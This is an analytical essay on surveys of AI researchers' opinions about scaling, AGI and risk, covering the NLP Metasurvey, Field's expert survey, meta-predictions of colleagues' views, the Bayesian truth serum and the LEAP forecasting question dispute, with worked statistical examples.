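Researchers could test part of the sufficiency statement by training a model with today's computing power and data, but only the training methods in common use in May 2022, and comparing it with current systems on an agreed list of NLP problems. The smaller the gap in performance, the more of the progress since then would be due to scale rather than newer techniques. A full test would be extremely expensive, but a developer could learn a good deal by publishing results for the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

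The 17% who agreed with the statement would be proved right as soon as the old techniques solved every problem on the list. But the statement allows for all the resources that could exist this century, so until 2100 a supporter can always answer the 83% who disagreed by saying that the next increase in scale will be enough. Steadily shrinking gains from each increase would still be strong evidence for the majority.

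The statements about linguistic structure and inductive bias could be refuted. If systems without these features solve the important problems, the features were not necessary, even if they helped along the way. Judges would have to agree in advance which problems are important and what counts as a practical solution. The prediction about the five most-cited systems of 2030 is the easiest to check because it has a date and anyone can count citations, although people could still dispute what "clear inspiration" means.

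Progress is least relevant to the complaint that the field focuses too much on scale. Success is some evidence that the money was well spent, but it does not show what the same money would have achieved elsewhere. Nor does it resolve objections to the power of private firms or the carbon footprint of large models.

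## Whether a split vote amounts to polarisation

A vote of 58% to 42% shows how many people are on each side of a question, but not how far apart their views are. A polarised group, with distant camps and few people in between, can produce the same vote as a group in which almost everyone leans slightly to one side.

Social scientists have divided polarisation into parts they can measure. In *Have Americans' Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?* (1996), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio, John Evans and Bethany Bryson looked at four: how widely opinions spread, whether they form two separate peaks, whether a person's opinion on one issue predicts their opinions on others, and whether social groups hold different opinions. They found little growth in polarisation on most issues since the 1970s, but opinions on abortion had moved apart, and so had those of Republicans and Democrats.

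*Understanding Polarization* (Aaron Bramson and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes nine senses of polarisation. One is size parity, meaning that the opposing groups are about equally large. A vote close to 50% is at most evidence of size parity, and only if there are opposing groups.

### How two different groups can produce the same vote

Suppose two groups of researchers answer a question on the Metasurvey's four-point scale. As in Michael and colleagues' analysis, full agreement scores 1, weak agreement 0.5, weak disagreement −0.5 and full disagreement −1.

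| | Agree (1) | Weakly agree (0.5) | Weakly disagree (−0.5) | Disagree (−1) | Total agreeing | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild group | 8% | 50% | 34% | 8% | 58% | 0.36 |
| Divided group | 48% | 10% | 8% | 34% | 58% | 0.84 |

The variance is the average squared distance between the individual scores and the group's mean score. On this scale it is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if half of the group fully agrees and half fully disagrees. The quickest way to work it out is to take the average of the squared scores and subtract the square of the mean. For the mild group:

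- Mean: (0.08 × 1) + (0.50 × 0.5) − (0.34 × 0.5) − (0.08 × 1) = 0.08
- Average squared score: (0.16 × 1) + (0.84 × 0.25) = 0.37
- Variance: 0.37 − 0.08² ≈ 0.36

The same steps for the divided group give a mean of 0.15, an average squared score of 0.865 and a variance of about 0.84. A headline would report "58% agree" for both groups. But 82% of the divided group gave a full answer, while 84% of the mild group gave a weak answer, and many of those weak answerers might easily be persuaded to change sides.

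The scores are a convention, and nobody knows whether a researcher who weakly agrees is half as convinced as one who fully agrees. A scale with no midpoint also leaves a gap at zero in every chart of the results, even if the underlying opinions form a single peak around zero, so the gap is not evidence of two camps. The evidence would be better if more researchers chose the outer answers than the inner ones, as they do in the divided group.

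### What the Metasurvey's totals allow

Michael and colleagues drew the four shares for each statement as coloured bars without printing the numbers, but the totals they did print limit the possible variance. The variance is smallest if every respondent gave a weak answer and largest if nobody did.

| Statement | Agreed | Smallest possible variance | Largest possible variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI should be a significant priority | 58% | 0.24 | 0.97 |
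| Recent models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Scaling existing techniques will be sufficient | 17% | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 0.20 | 0.81 |

The limits for the two AGI statements are too wide for the totals to show whether respondents were polarised. Either vote could have come from a group milder than the mild group above, or from one more divided than the divided group. If half of the respondents on each side of the priority statement had chosen a full answer, the variance would be about 0.61.

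There is some reason to expect a figure towards the lower end. Michael and colleagues counted even the slightest leaning as a weak answer, so they caution that their totals probably include many people who do not strongly hold the opinion recorded for them. But this caution applies to the 32 statements in general and does not show how strongly people held their views on any one of them, and some people feel strongly about AGI.

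The limits are more informative about the claim that scaling is sufficient. Even if every respondent had been certain of their answer, the variance could not have exceeded 0.56, far below the 0.84 of the divided group. There could still be a small and fervent camp, but if 17% of a field were certain that a claim was true and the other 83% were certain that it was false, most people would say the field had a dissident minority rather than that it was split in two.

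### What a neutral option changes

The Metasurvey had no neutral answer, which can make a large difference to the results. In the 2024 UCL survey, 51% of respondents said that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI, 24% disagreed and about a quarter were neutral, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*.

If the survey had forced that neutral quarter to choose, the result could have ranged from 51% against 49%, if they had all chosen "no", to 76% against 24%, if they had all chosen "yes". A reporter would call the first an even split and the second a large majority, although the underlying opinions would be the same. If the Metasurvey had offered a neutral option, its 58% for AGI as a priority might have fallen below half.

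A neutral answer can mean that the respondent has no opinion, sees good arguments on both sides, or dislikes the question. Some respondents probably answered neutrally because they disliked the word "inevitably". A researcher who puts the chance of AGI at 90% does not think it inevitable, and the question gave no date, so she could not express her view by naming a distant one.

Tech Brew's headline describes these researchers as "split", but the word does not fit their answers on benefits and risks well. 54% said that AI has more benefits than risks, 33% said the two are roughly equal, and only 9% said the risks are greater. Opinion was closer on whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible, with about 40% saying it should not and 29% saying it should.

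The UCL answers do show some alignment across issues. Respondents who considered AGI inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks. Such correlations are worth examining because close votes on several questions are much stronger evidence of polarisation if the same people vote together each time.

### Whether the same people take the same side

Michael and colleagues measured this with Spearman correlations, which show how well respondents' rankings on two questions match. A negative figure means that agreement with one statement tends to go with disagreement with the other. Opinions on whether a text-only model could understand language turned out to predict several others:

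| Statement | Correlation with "a text-only model could understand language" |
|---|---|
| Recent models are significant steps towards AGI | +0.42 |
| Scaling existing techniques will be sufficient | +0.30 |
| NLP should draw more on neighbouring sciences | −0.30 |
| The field focuses too much on scale | −0.35 |
| Explicit linguistic structure will be necessary | −0.38 |

This pattern is what one would expect if the field had two schools. Michael and colleagues call them "LM optimists" and "LM pessimists" (LM stands for language model), but add that people hold diverse sets of opinions and that "individuals cannot be cleanly split into these camps". Optimists think that models can understand language and that scaling leads to something important. Pessimists think the field has focused too much on scale and should learn more from linguistics and cognitive science.

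The size of the correlations supports this warning. If two yes-or-no questions each divide a group in half, and the correlation between the answers is 0.42, about 29% of the group will say yes to one and no to the other. Almost nobody would do that if the group consisted of two disciplined camps. Since 0.42 is among the highest correlations between different parts of the questionnaire, even more people would give mixed answers on most other pairs of questions.

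Real alignment may be somewhat stronger than these figures show. Each opinion was measured by a single answer, probably a hasty one, and random error in such answers pulls correlations towards zero. A better survey would ask several questions about each issue and combine the answers.

Differences between social groups were weaker still. The strongest correlation between a personal characteristic and an opinion was only −0.25, with people in industry less likely to think that private firms have too much influence on the field. Michael and colleagues conclude that opinions vary more within demographic groups than between them. The Metasurvey therefore offers little sign of polarisation by employer, country or gender, despite noticeable gaps on some questions.

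### What the component analysis found

The team also used principal component analysis to look for patterns across the whole questionnaire. This method finds the weighted combination of answers on which respondents differ most, then the combination that accounts for most of the remaining differences, and so on. Each combination is called a component, and the share of variance it explains is the proportion of all the differences between respondents that it accounts for.

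The first component, which Michael and colleagues named "Scaling Maximalism", explained 11.7% of the variance. People at one end think that models can understand language, that linguistic structure is unnecessary, that the field does not focus too much on scale and that the carbon footprint of training is not a major concern. People at the other end think the reverse. The second component, "Concern about Fast Progress", explained 5.5%, and the belief that AGI should be a priority contributed most to it.

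Opinions about AGI's importance are therefore largely separate from opinions about scale. On the first component, enthusiasm for large models goes with little concern about the carbon footprint, while on the second, taking AGI seriously goes with more concern about it. Taking AGI seriously also goes with the view that releasing easily misused systems is unethical. Some of the people who want their colleagues to think about AGI are evidently worried about it, and they do not form a single group with the enthusiasts for scale.

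The team needed 34 components to account for 80% of the variance, and inferred that dividing researchers into a few camps, such as pro-scale and anti-scale, would miss a lot of disagreement within each camp. That inference is reasonable, but the 11.7% figure is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The analysis covered 101 features, including dozens of personal details such as country and job, and opinions on topics far from scaling, such as anonymous peer review. Even a sharp split over scaling would not explain much of the variance across all of these. The moderate correlations between statements about the same dispute are better evidence against a division into a few camps.

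Principal component analysis cannot find camps by itself either. It finds a line along which people differ, but they could be spread evenly along that line or bunched at its two ends. A plot of each respondent's position on the first component would show whether they form two clusters with a gap between them, but Michael and colleagues did not report one.

### Two world views among 111 experts

Field makes a stronger claim, that AI experts cluster into two world views. Experts with the first view see AI as a "controllable tool". They think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Experts with the second view see AI as an "uncontrollable agent". They think that advanced systems will develop drives to preserve themselves and gain control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic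 risks.

The evidence is a network diagram that joins two beliefs with a line if their correlation is statistically significant and at least 0.25, which is a low threshold. Field describes the belief that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about as highly correlated with other beliefs, but its strongest correlation with any of the other eight statements was 0.33. The diagram shows which beliefs tend to go together. It does not show whether the respondents fall into two groups, and Field did not report a cluster analysis of them.

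At least a fifth of respondents accepted both a "tool" belief and an "agent" belief. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, which adds up to 120%. These answers are compatible, since a person can think a danger is exaggerated and still want specialists to watch for it.

Field published the spread of the answers, so we can compare them with the invented groups. On a scale from −1 to 1, the variances for the nine statements run from about 0.27 to 0.44. Answers spread evenly across the five points would give 0.5, and two opposite camps would give close to 1. Field's scale had a neutral midpoint, which lowers the variance, but the figures are still much closer to the mild group's variance than to the divided group's.

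Answers to a question about when to build AGI followed a similar pattern. Of the respondents, 23% wanted developers to go as fast as possible, 28% wanted AGI soon but not as fast as possible, 42% wanted it eventually but not soon, and 7% never wanted it. Combining the first two answers and the last two gives a nearly even split, 51% to 49%, but 70% of respondents chose one of the two moderate answers.

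The main gap in this sample is between AI safety researchers and everyone else. On the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. On the statement that people can always switch off a badly behaved AI, the averages were 1.29, 2.93 and 2.71 respectively. Academics and industry staff were never more than about 0.4 apart on any statement. However, the gap between safety researchers and the rest depends on about ten people, most of whom came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

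The gap also has little to do with whether researchers expect AI to be a tool or an agent. Safety researchers averaged 2.57 and academics 3.09 on whether future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 3.71 and 3.35 on whether drives for self-preservation will emerge. These differences are modest, and the two groups disagreed much more about how dangerous future AI will be.

Field suggests that some scepticism about risk comes from not knowing the safety literature. Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always switch an AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so their worry may explain their knowledge. Field also gave each participant one of four short texts, chosen at random, and found no significant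 change of opinion afterwards. Field takes this as a sign of robust world views, but it may equally be that one short text is too little to change opinions, or that the 87 people who reached that stage were too few to detect a small effect.

### Frontier labs and universities

Interviews show the reasons for a disagreement better than a five-point scale does. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about the "intelligence explosion", a process in which AI develops better and better AI, more and more quickly, until the process no longer needs people.

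The researchers at frontier companies (in this study, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through step-by-step improvements. Academics more often saw fundamental obstacles that would require new ideas, and were more sceptical of explosive growth. Some doubted that language models could produce or recognise an idea that changes a field. The division was not complete, since one professor said he saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student.

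The interviewees offered several explanations for the divide. At the companies, managers encourage discussion of self-improving AI, and staff have seen earlier predictions of failure turn out wrong. At universities, scepticism is a professional habit, and one interviewee said that people who raise the subject there risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Strong believers also often leave universities for the companies. Sceptics added that companies have a motive to exaggerate because they need to impress investors. First-hand experience would be a reason to trust the company researchers more, but commercial pressure would be a reason to trust them less.

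This is the best evidence of polarisation between groups in any of these studies, but it comes from seven current company researchers and nine academics. Field and colleagues did not choose participants at random. They invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through personal networks or other participants' recommendations. One author developed the interview themes alone, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have sorted the comments the same way. The team used the language model Claude to classify each transcript for the charts comparing groups.

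The two groups also agreed on much. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Fifteen, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished carrying out experiments from deciding which ones are worth doing, and often expected the second to be harder to automate. The groups differed over how hard automation would be and how soon it would happen, which is a narrower disagreement than one over whether it could happen at all.

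### Separate verdicts on AGI and scaling

Researchers disagree about AGI, but nobody has shown that they are polarised. The vote on making it a priority was fairly close, but the Metasurvey's published totals don't show how strongly respondents felt. Field's statement that AGI is too far away to worry about is a rough substitute, since it also concerns how much attention AGI deserves. Forty-two per cent agreed with it, and the variance was about 0.43 on a scale from −1 to 1, which fits answers spread across the whole range better than answers clustered at the two ends. The gap between companies and universities could be real polarisation between groups, and a larger random sample might confirm it.

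The case against polarisation is stronger on whether scaling is sufficient, because opinion is lopsided. In Field's sample, 27% agreed that existing machine learning methods can produce AGI, with a variance of only about 0.35. Safety researchers, the group most worried about AI, were more inclined to agree than academics (an average of 3.57 against 2.40).

The broader dispute over whether large models deserve their dominance comes closer to polarisation. It links opinions about language understanding, linguistics, private firms and carbon emissions, and it is the main line of difference in the Metasurvey. But the links are moderate, and many researchers combine views from both sides. The Metasurvey also found that 72% thought the field too focused on scale, but that figure doesn't show how strongly they held the view. The individual answers would show this, and a plot of respondents along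 the first component would show whether the field has two schools or a continuous range of opinion.

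## What researchers think their colleagues believe

Respondents to the Metasurvey expected nearly half of their colleagues to accept that scaling is sufficient, but only 17% did. Michael and colleagues use the term "false sociological belief" for a community's mistaken belief about what its own members think, and they designed half of their questionnaire to find such beliefs.

### How the meta-questions worked

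After each group of statements, Michael and colleagues asked meta-questions, in which respondents predicted how many researchers would agree with each statement, fully or weakly. Respondents were told to think of the survey's target group and to ignore anyone who would not take a side. They chose from five equal bands, from 0–20% to 80–100%. The team counted each choice as the midpoint of its band (10, 30, 50, 70 or 90), then compared the average with the share who had agreed.

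Suppose 15% of respondents choose the lowest band, 25% the next, 30% the middle one, 20% the next and 10% the highest. The average prediction is (0.15 × 10) + (0.25 × 30) + (0.30 × 50) + (0.20 × 70) + (0.10 × 90) = 47%. The real predictions about scaling also averaged 47%, though they may have been distributed differently across the bands.

The bands make this a coarse measure. If every respondent had known that 17% would agree, they would all have chosen the lowest band, and the average would have come out at 10%. A gap of less than ten points can therefore arise from the bands alone. Many of the gaps were much larger:

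| Statement | Predicted | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling existing techniques will be sufficient | 47% | 17% | 30 too high |
| NLP should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 53% | 82% | 29 too low |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 65% | 88% | 23 too low |
| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical problems | 47% | 25% | 22 too high |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 48% | 67% | 19 too low |
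| The field focuses too much on scale | 58% | 72% | 14 too low |
| Most research on explainable models is on the wrong track | 36% | 50% | 14 too low |
| A text-only model could understand language | 49% | 51% | 2 too low |

Respondents knew that most colleagues thought the field too concerned with benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare their systems, but they didn't realise that nearly all did. On the question about neighbouring sciences such as cognitive science, only 11% chose the correct band, 80–100%. The other 89% predicted about 48% on average, so most respondents were more than one band too low.

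Predictions about AGI were much more accurate. Support for the two AGI statements was 58% and 57%, and Michael and colleagues report that the predictions were split in a similar way. They conclude that AGI is controversial and that the community knows it. However, an accurate average is weak evidence that the community knows this. If every supporter of making AGI a priority had predicted 90% agreement and every opponent had predicted 10%, the average prediction would have been (0.58 × 90) + (0.42 × 10), or about 56%. That would nearly match the actual 58%, even though no respondent would have expected a close vote.

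Something similar happened when respondents predicted how many would want governments to regulate NLP systems. Their average prediction of 41% was accurate, but 31% of them chose the lowest band, so others must have guessed far too high.

### Whether respondents were guessing

Respondents also rated their confidence in their predictions. The 5% who called themselves "completely confident" did worst, with an average error of 20.9 points, and the 13% who were "slightly confident" did best, with 18.5. The most confident group also skipped more of the meta-questions. But 5% of the sample is only about 16 people, and the difference between the two groups is small.

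Going by the published results, both groups would have guessed more accurately by ticking the middle band for all 32 statements. That would have given an average error of about 16 points, lower than that of any confidence group. Picking bands at random would have given an error of about 29 points. Individual respondents therefore knew something about their colleagues' views, but most would have done better to answer "about half" every time.

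This matters because guessing can produce gaps that look like false beliefs. Michael and colleagues raise the possibility themselves, noting that people who are unsure tend to drift towards the middle of a range. Suppose a share *g* of respondents guess at random, and the rest know the right answer. The guesses average 50, so the average prediction will be:

(1 − *g*) × actual + *g* × 50

Guessing pulls every average towards 50. It makes unpopular views look more popular than they are, and popular views less so, even if nobody holds a false belief. Rearranging the formula gives the share of guessers needed to explain a particular gap:

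*g* = (predicted − actual) / (50 − actual)

For the sufficiency of scaling, this is (47 − 17) / (50 − 17), or about 0.91.

| Statement | Share of guessers needed |
|---|---|
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 0.61 |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 0.64 |
| NLP should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 0.91 |
| Scaling existing techniques will be sufficient | 0.91 |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious value | No share is enough |
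| Most research on explainable models is on the wrong track | No share is enough |

If 60% of respondents had picked bands at random and the rest had always picked the right one, the average error would have been about 19 points, close to what Michael and colleagues found. That share of guessers is high but possible, so guessing could explain all of the gaps on benchmarks and on the focus on scale, and those gaps are poor evidence that researchers held false beliefs about each other.

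A share of 0.9 is much harder to believe. It would have produced an average error of about 27 points, well above even the worst group's, and kept the average prediction for every statement between 46% and 54%, because the remaining tenth of respondents could not have moved it further. The 65% for benchmarks and the 36% for explainable models both lie outside that range. Respondents would need to have guessed far more often about scaling, one of the most discussed topics in their field, than about explainable models.

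Michael and colleagues report that predictions about whether scaling is sufficient varied widely, so respondents did not simply guess the middle band, which would have kept their errors small. For the average to reach 47%, at least 46% of respondents must have chosen a band above the correct one. Some of them may have had no real opinion about their colleagues' views, but a large share of the field did not know that its members overwhelmingly rejected the claim that scaling is sufficient.

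Guessing pulls average predictions towards 50%, so it cannot explain the gap between predicted and actual agreement on statements that about half of respondents agreed with. Respondents predicted 36% agreement with one such statement, about explainable models. They also underestimated by 12 to 19 points how many colleagues thought linguistic structure necessary (50%) and how many thought expert-designed inductive biases necessary (51%). On whether most NLP research is of dubious value, the average prediction and the actual figure were on opposite sides of 50%, which guessing alone could not have caused.

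These gaps might also partly reflect people's tendency to agree with survey statements, which Michael and colleagues did not test for by reversing theirs. This tendency could have raised actual agreement above what respondents predicted. It cannot explain the gap on scaling, though, because extra agreement would have brought the 17% closer to the prediction.

The sample could also have created gaps. Respondents predicted the views of the whole target group, but the "actual" figures come from the roughly 5% of it who took part. If the 47% predicted for scaling was right for the whole group, about 49% of the researchers who did not take part must have held that view, nearly three times the share among those who did, and bias that strong is unlikely. On neighbouring sciences, respondents from industry agreed less often than academics (68% against 85%), but 68% is still well above the predicted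 53%.

Respondents also seem to have misjudged their colleagues' views on where the next decade's most influential advances would come from. Asked to rank five options by how popular they expected each to be, only 12% put the actual favourite, problem formulation and task design, first, compared with about 20% if they had ranked at random. The ranking data were messy, however, because a fifth of those who answered put "other" at the top, apparently having numbered the list backwards. The team reversed their rankings.

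### Why researchers misjudge one another

Social psychologists call it "pluralistic ignorance" when most members of a group privately reject a view but think that most of the others accept it. In a well-known 1993 study, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that Princeton students, who saw each other drinking but did not see each other's doubts about it, believed the average student was more comfortable with campus drinking habits than they were themselves.

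Researchers can see what their colleagues publish but rarely hear what they think of it. A doctoral student may spend months raising a benchmark score because reviewers expect it. Her colleagues conclude from her paper that she cares about benchmarks, and she concludes the same about them from theirs. In 2022, researchers could also see companies building ever larger language models, and may have inferred that the people building them believed size was enough. But someone can build a larger model just because it is the surest way to get a better result this year.

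On average, opponents of the scaling claim expected more than twice as many colleagues to accept it as actually did. Even if every supporter had chosen the top band, the opponents' predictions must have averaged at least 38% to bring the overall average to 47%. This is a mild form of pluralistic ignorance, since respondents on average expected a roughly even split, not a majority for scaling.

Michael and colleagues suggest another reason respondents underestimated support for neighbouring sciences. Many researchers may want work that draws on these sciences but not know how to get useful results from it. Little of it then appears in print, and readers may mistake its scarcity for a lack of interest.

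The false-consensus effect is the tendency to think one's own choices are more common than people who chose differently think they are. Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House demonstrated it in 1977 by asking students to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board. Both the students who agreed and those who refused thought most others would make the same choice they had.

False consensus probably influenced individual predictions in the Metasurvey, but it does not explain the large gaps well. If everyone had projected their own view onto the whole field, with supporters of the scaling claim choosing the top band and opponents the bottom one, the average prediction would have been about 24%. For the claim about neighbouring sciences, it would have been about 76%. Both figures are much closer to actual support than respondents' predictions were, because the majority's projections would have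 had the most influence on the average. False consensus is a more serious worry for AGI, where it could have made a badly informed group look well informed.

Michael and colleagues give more weight to the influence of vocal people, especially on social media. Of their respondents, 18% posted regularly on Twitter, and 58% followed discussions there without posting much. A typical reader would have judged the field by a small and unusually outspoken part of it. If scaling enthusiasts posted more than doubters, this would explain why respondents overestimated support for scale and underestimated support for linguistics.

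Loud voices might also explain why respondents misjudged support for rules about anonymous peer review, which people had argued over fiercely on Twitter. On average, they predicted that 51% would support restrictions on circulating papers under review, but 63% did. Guessing could have caused most of a gap this small. If loud voices were responsible, the 21% who rarely or never looked at Twitter should have made better predictions than the rest, unless they picked up the same impression at conferences or from the news. The survey recorded Twitter use, so comparing the two groups would test this directly.

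Pluralistic ignorance and the influence of outspoken people probably both contributed. People who think they are in a minority have a reason to keep quiet, which leaves more of the public discussion to their opponents.

### How predictions about others can improve a survey

In 2004 Dražen Prelec, a behavioural economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, showed how survey designers could use such predictions to encourage honest answers. His method, the Bayesian truth serum, is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check. Each person gives an opinion and predicts how common each opinion will be. Their score has two parts. One part rewards accurate predictions. The other rewards people whose own answer is more common than the group predicted, and is roughly the logarithm of the ratio between that answer's actual share and its average predicted share.

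83% of respondents disagreed with the scaling claim, while the average prediction was that 53% would. Each person who disagreed would have earned about ln(0.83 / 0.53) = 0.45 points, and each person who agreed would have lost about one point, since ln(0.17 / 0.47) = −1.02.

This system rewards people for giving answers that turn out to be surprisingly common, and Prelec's insight was that a perfectly rational person does this best by telling the truth. Someone who doubts that scaling is enough should treat her own doubt as a small piece of evidence about her colleagues, who have read many of the same papers. She should therefore expect doubt to be more common than the average colleague expects, so her honest answer is the one most likely to score well. Michael and colleagues did not score anyone this way. They gave $10 to charity for each respondent, whatever the answers, so respondents had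 no financial reason to avoid answering just to show which side they were on.

Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy extended the idea in 2017 to choosing the correct answer to a factual question. Their "surprisingly popular" rule is to pick the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, even if it loses the vote. Their best-known example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes because it is a large and famous city, and they expect others to say the same. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect most people to say yes, because they know the mistake is common. If 65% say yes but the average prediction is that 87% will, "no" gets 35% of the vote instead of the expected 13%, and the rule correctly selects it.

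For the scaling claim, the rule selects "scaling is not sufficient", which is also the majority's answer. Whether this agreement should increase confidence in that answer depends on where the predictions came from.

The rule assumes that people know what share of their group would vote for the claim if it were true and what share would if it were false, but don't know whether it is true. Each person's prediction is then an average of the two shares, weighted by how likely they think the claim is. The actual share is one of these two and the predictions fall between them, so the correct answer is always more popular than predicted.

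These assumptions fit the scaling claim badly. Suppose the claim is false, so that 17% is the share of researchers who agree with it in that case, and let *s* be the percentage who would have agreed in 2022 if it were true. For the average prediction to reach 47%, respondents must have given the claim an average probability of 30 / (*s* − 17). But 83% of them rejected the claim and presumably thought it less than 50% likely. Even if all the others were certain of it, the average probability could not have been more than about 0.58, so *s* must have been at least 68%.

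The rule applies only if respondents believed that, were scaling going to be sufficient by 2100, at least two thirds of researchers would already have recognised this in 2022. Hardly anyone can have believed that, since the evidence available by then gave little indication of what computers could do at the end of the century. The high predictions more likely came from publicity or guesswork than from the reasoning the rule depends on.

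The surprisingly popular rule adds nothing to a majority vote if everyone guesses how others will answer. The average prediction is then 50%, so the surprisingly popular answer to any yes-or-no question is the one with the most votes.

Linguistic structure is a harder case for the rule because the vote was tied. Far more respondents than predicted thought explicit structure was necessary, so the rule favours that view. For the same reason, it favours the view that expert-designed inductive biases are necessary. Progress since 2022 has given little support to either view. If outspoken researchers had made linguistics seem less popular than it was, its supporters would have outnumbered predictions whether or not they were right.

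The rule might work better on narrower questions, such as whether a given model will pass a given test next year. A small group of specialists could know the answer and also know why most of their colleagues would get it wrong.

### When a prediction about colleagues passed for a probability

The LEAP team used predictions about colleagues for a different purpose, to turn a matter of opinion, whether AI progress has been "rapid", into a forecast they could score by counting how many experts say it has. In LEAP's first wave, in the summer of 2025, Murphy and colleagues described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030. They asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at that point, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

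Murphy and colleagues asked experts about a share of votes, and the answers averaged 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. But in their report, released on 10 November 2025, they presented the first figure as a probability, writing that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario. The press also reported it as a probability, and Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* presented it as the odds that experts gave to the technology leaders' timeline.

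Four days after the release, Bouchard (2025) criticised the question in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Bouchard's first complaint was that even the slow scenario included far too much progress for the bottom of the scale. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher. Bouchard feared that this would push respondents towards higher forecasts.

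Murphy replied that the question asked only for the *best* match, so anyone who expected less progress could still choose "slow". Some respondents had told the team that the slow scenario had already arrived. Language models have since met or passed the slow scenario's standard for programming, so that part was not too ambitious. The question's wording could still have influenced the answers, and to find out, the team would have to give a different version to a random half of the panel.

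On 20 November, Bouchard added the more damaging objection, that the experts' estimates don't show how confident they were in them. An expert who wrote that 30% of panellists would choose "slow" could have been 51% sure or 99% sure of that figure. Bouchard compared this to election forecasts, where a forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote is not giving that candidate a 55% chance of winning, and may well think victory almost certain.

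In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous writer titotal showed that the survey report had confused three quantities: the chance that progress will be rapid, the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of panellists who will choose it. The report's main text described the first and a footnote described the second, but panellists had been asked for the third.

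A hypothetical expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it does not. On average, she should expect (0.23 × 85) + (0.77 × 20), or about 35%, of the panel to choose "rapid", which is well above her own probability. What she should forecast also depends on how the organisers score the answers. According to titotal, LEAP penalises the square of the error, which makes 35% her best answer. If it penalised the absolute size of the error, her best answer would be 20%, the result she thinks most likely.

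Working backwards from the published 23% gives very different probabilities, depending on how the expert expects the panel to behave:

| Expected share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Expected share if it is not | Chance of rapid progress implied by an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |
| 85% | 20% | 5% |

In the top row, the expert trusts the panel to judge correctly and unanimously, so the answer equals her probability. Outside such special cases, the 23% could reflect a much higher or much lower belief.

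It is also unclear which question the panellists thought they were answering. The text, including the scenarios, ran to three and a half pages and did not repeat the question at the end. At least one superforecaster, David Mathers, said on the forum that he had misread it. If most of the others had made the same mistake and given their own probability of rapid progress, the report's original wording would have been roughly right by accident.

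Murphy and Ezra Karger, another of the report's authors, defended the design. They wanted a question whose answers they could eventually check for accuracy, and they trusted the whole panel's judgement more than any one member's. Karger gave the example of a stubborn panellist who will call progress rapid whatever happens, but can still usefully forecast what the others will say. In titotal's view, a single number cannot separate beliefs about progress from beliefs about the panel. An answer of 50% might come from someone who trusts the panel and thinks rapid progress is as likely as not, or from someone who expects panellists to choose at random.

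By 2 December, the Forecasting Research Institute had corrected the wording. The report now states that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will say that the rapid scenario fits best. Karger maintained that the mistake had little effect on the report's main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence, and titotal agreed that it did not invalidate the rest of the report. But the misreported question was one of only a few about AI progress in general, and journalists could easily quote it.

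titotal recommended asking for the probability directly, even though nobody can score the answers, and adding questions about the panel that somebody can. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute went part of the way with its AGI question, which asked how likely a majority of the panel was to agree that AGI exists. The answer is a true probability, and the panel's later votes could be used to check it. It still combines a belief about AI with a belief about the panel, because an expert who is certain that AGI will arrive might answer 70% if she expects her colleagues to go on arguing about whether it meets the definition.

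## Comparing forecasts of when AI will match people

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do everything that people do for a living. The pooled forecast was a 50% chance by 2047 among researchers asked about tasks, and by 2116 among those asked about occupations. The survey assigned these questions at random, so the 69-year gap comes from the questions and not from a difference of opinion between two kinds of researcher. With 2,778 respondents and several random variations of wording, this survey is the best experiment so far on how the form of a question affects forecasts.

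### Every task and every occupation

The question about tasks concerned high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The question about occupations concerned full automation of labour (FAOL), which arrives when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that someone could build machines to do any job better than people and at lower cost. For both questions, respondents had to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and "think feasibility, not adoption".

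| | Usable answers | 10% likely by | 50% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 |
| FAOL (every occupation) | 774 | 2037 | 2116 |

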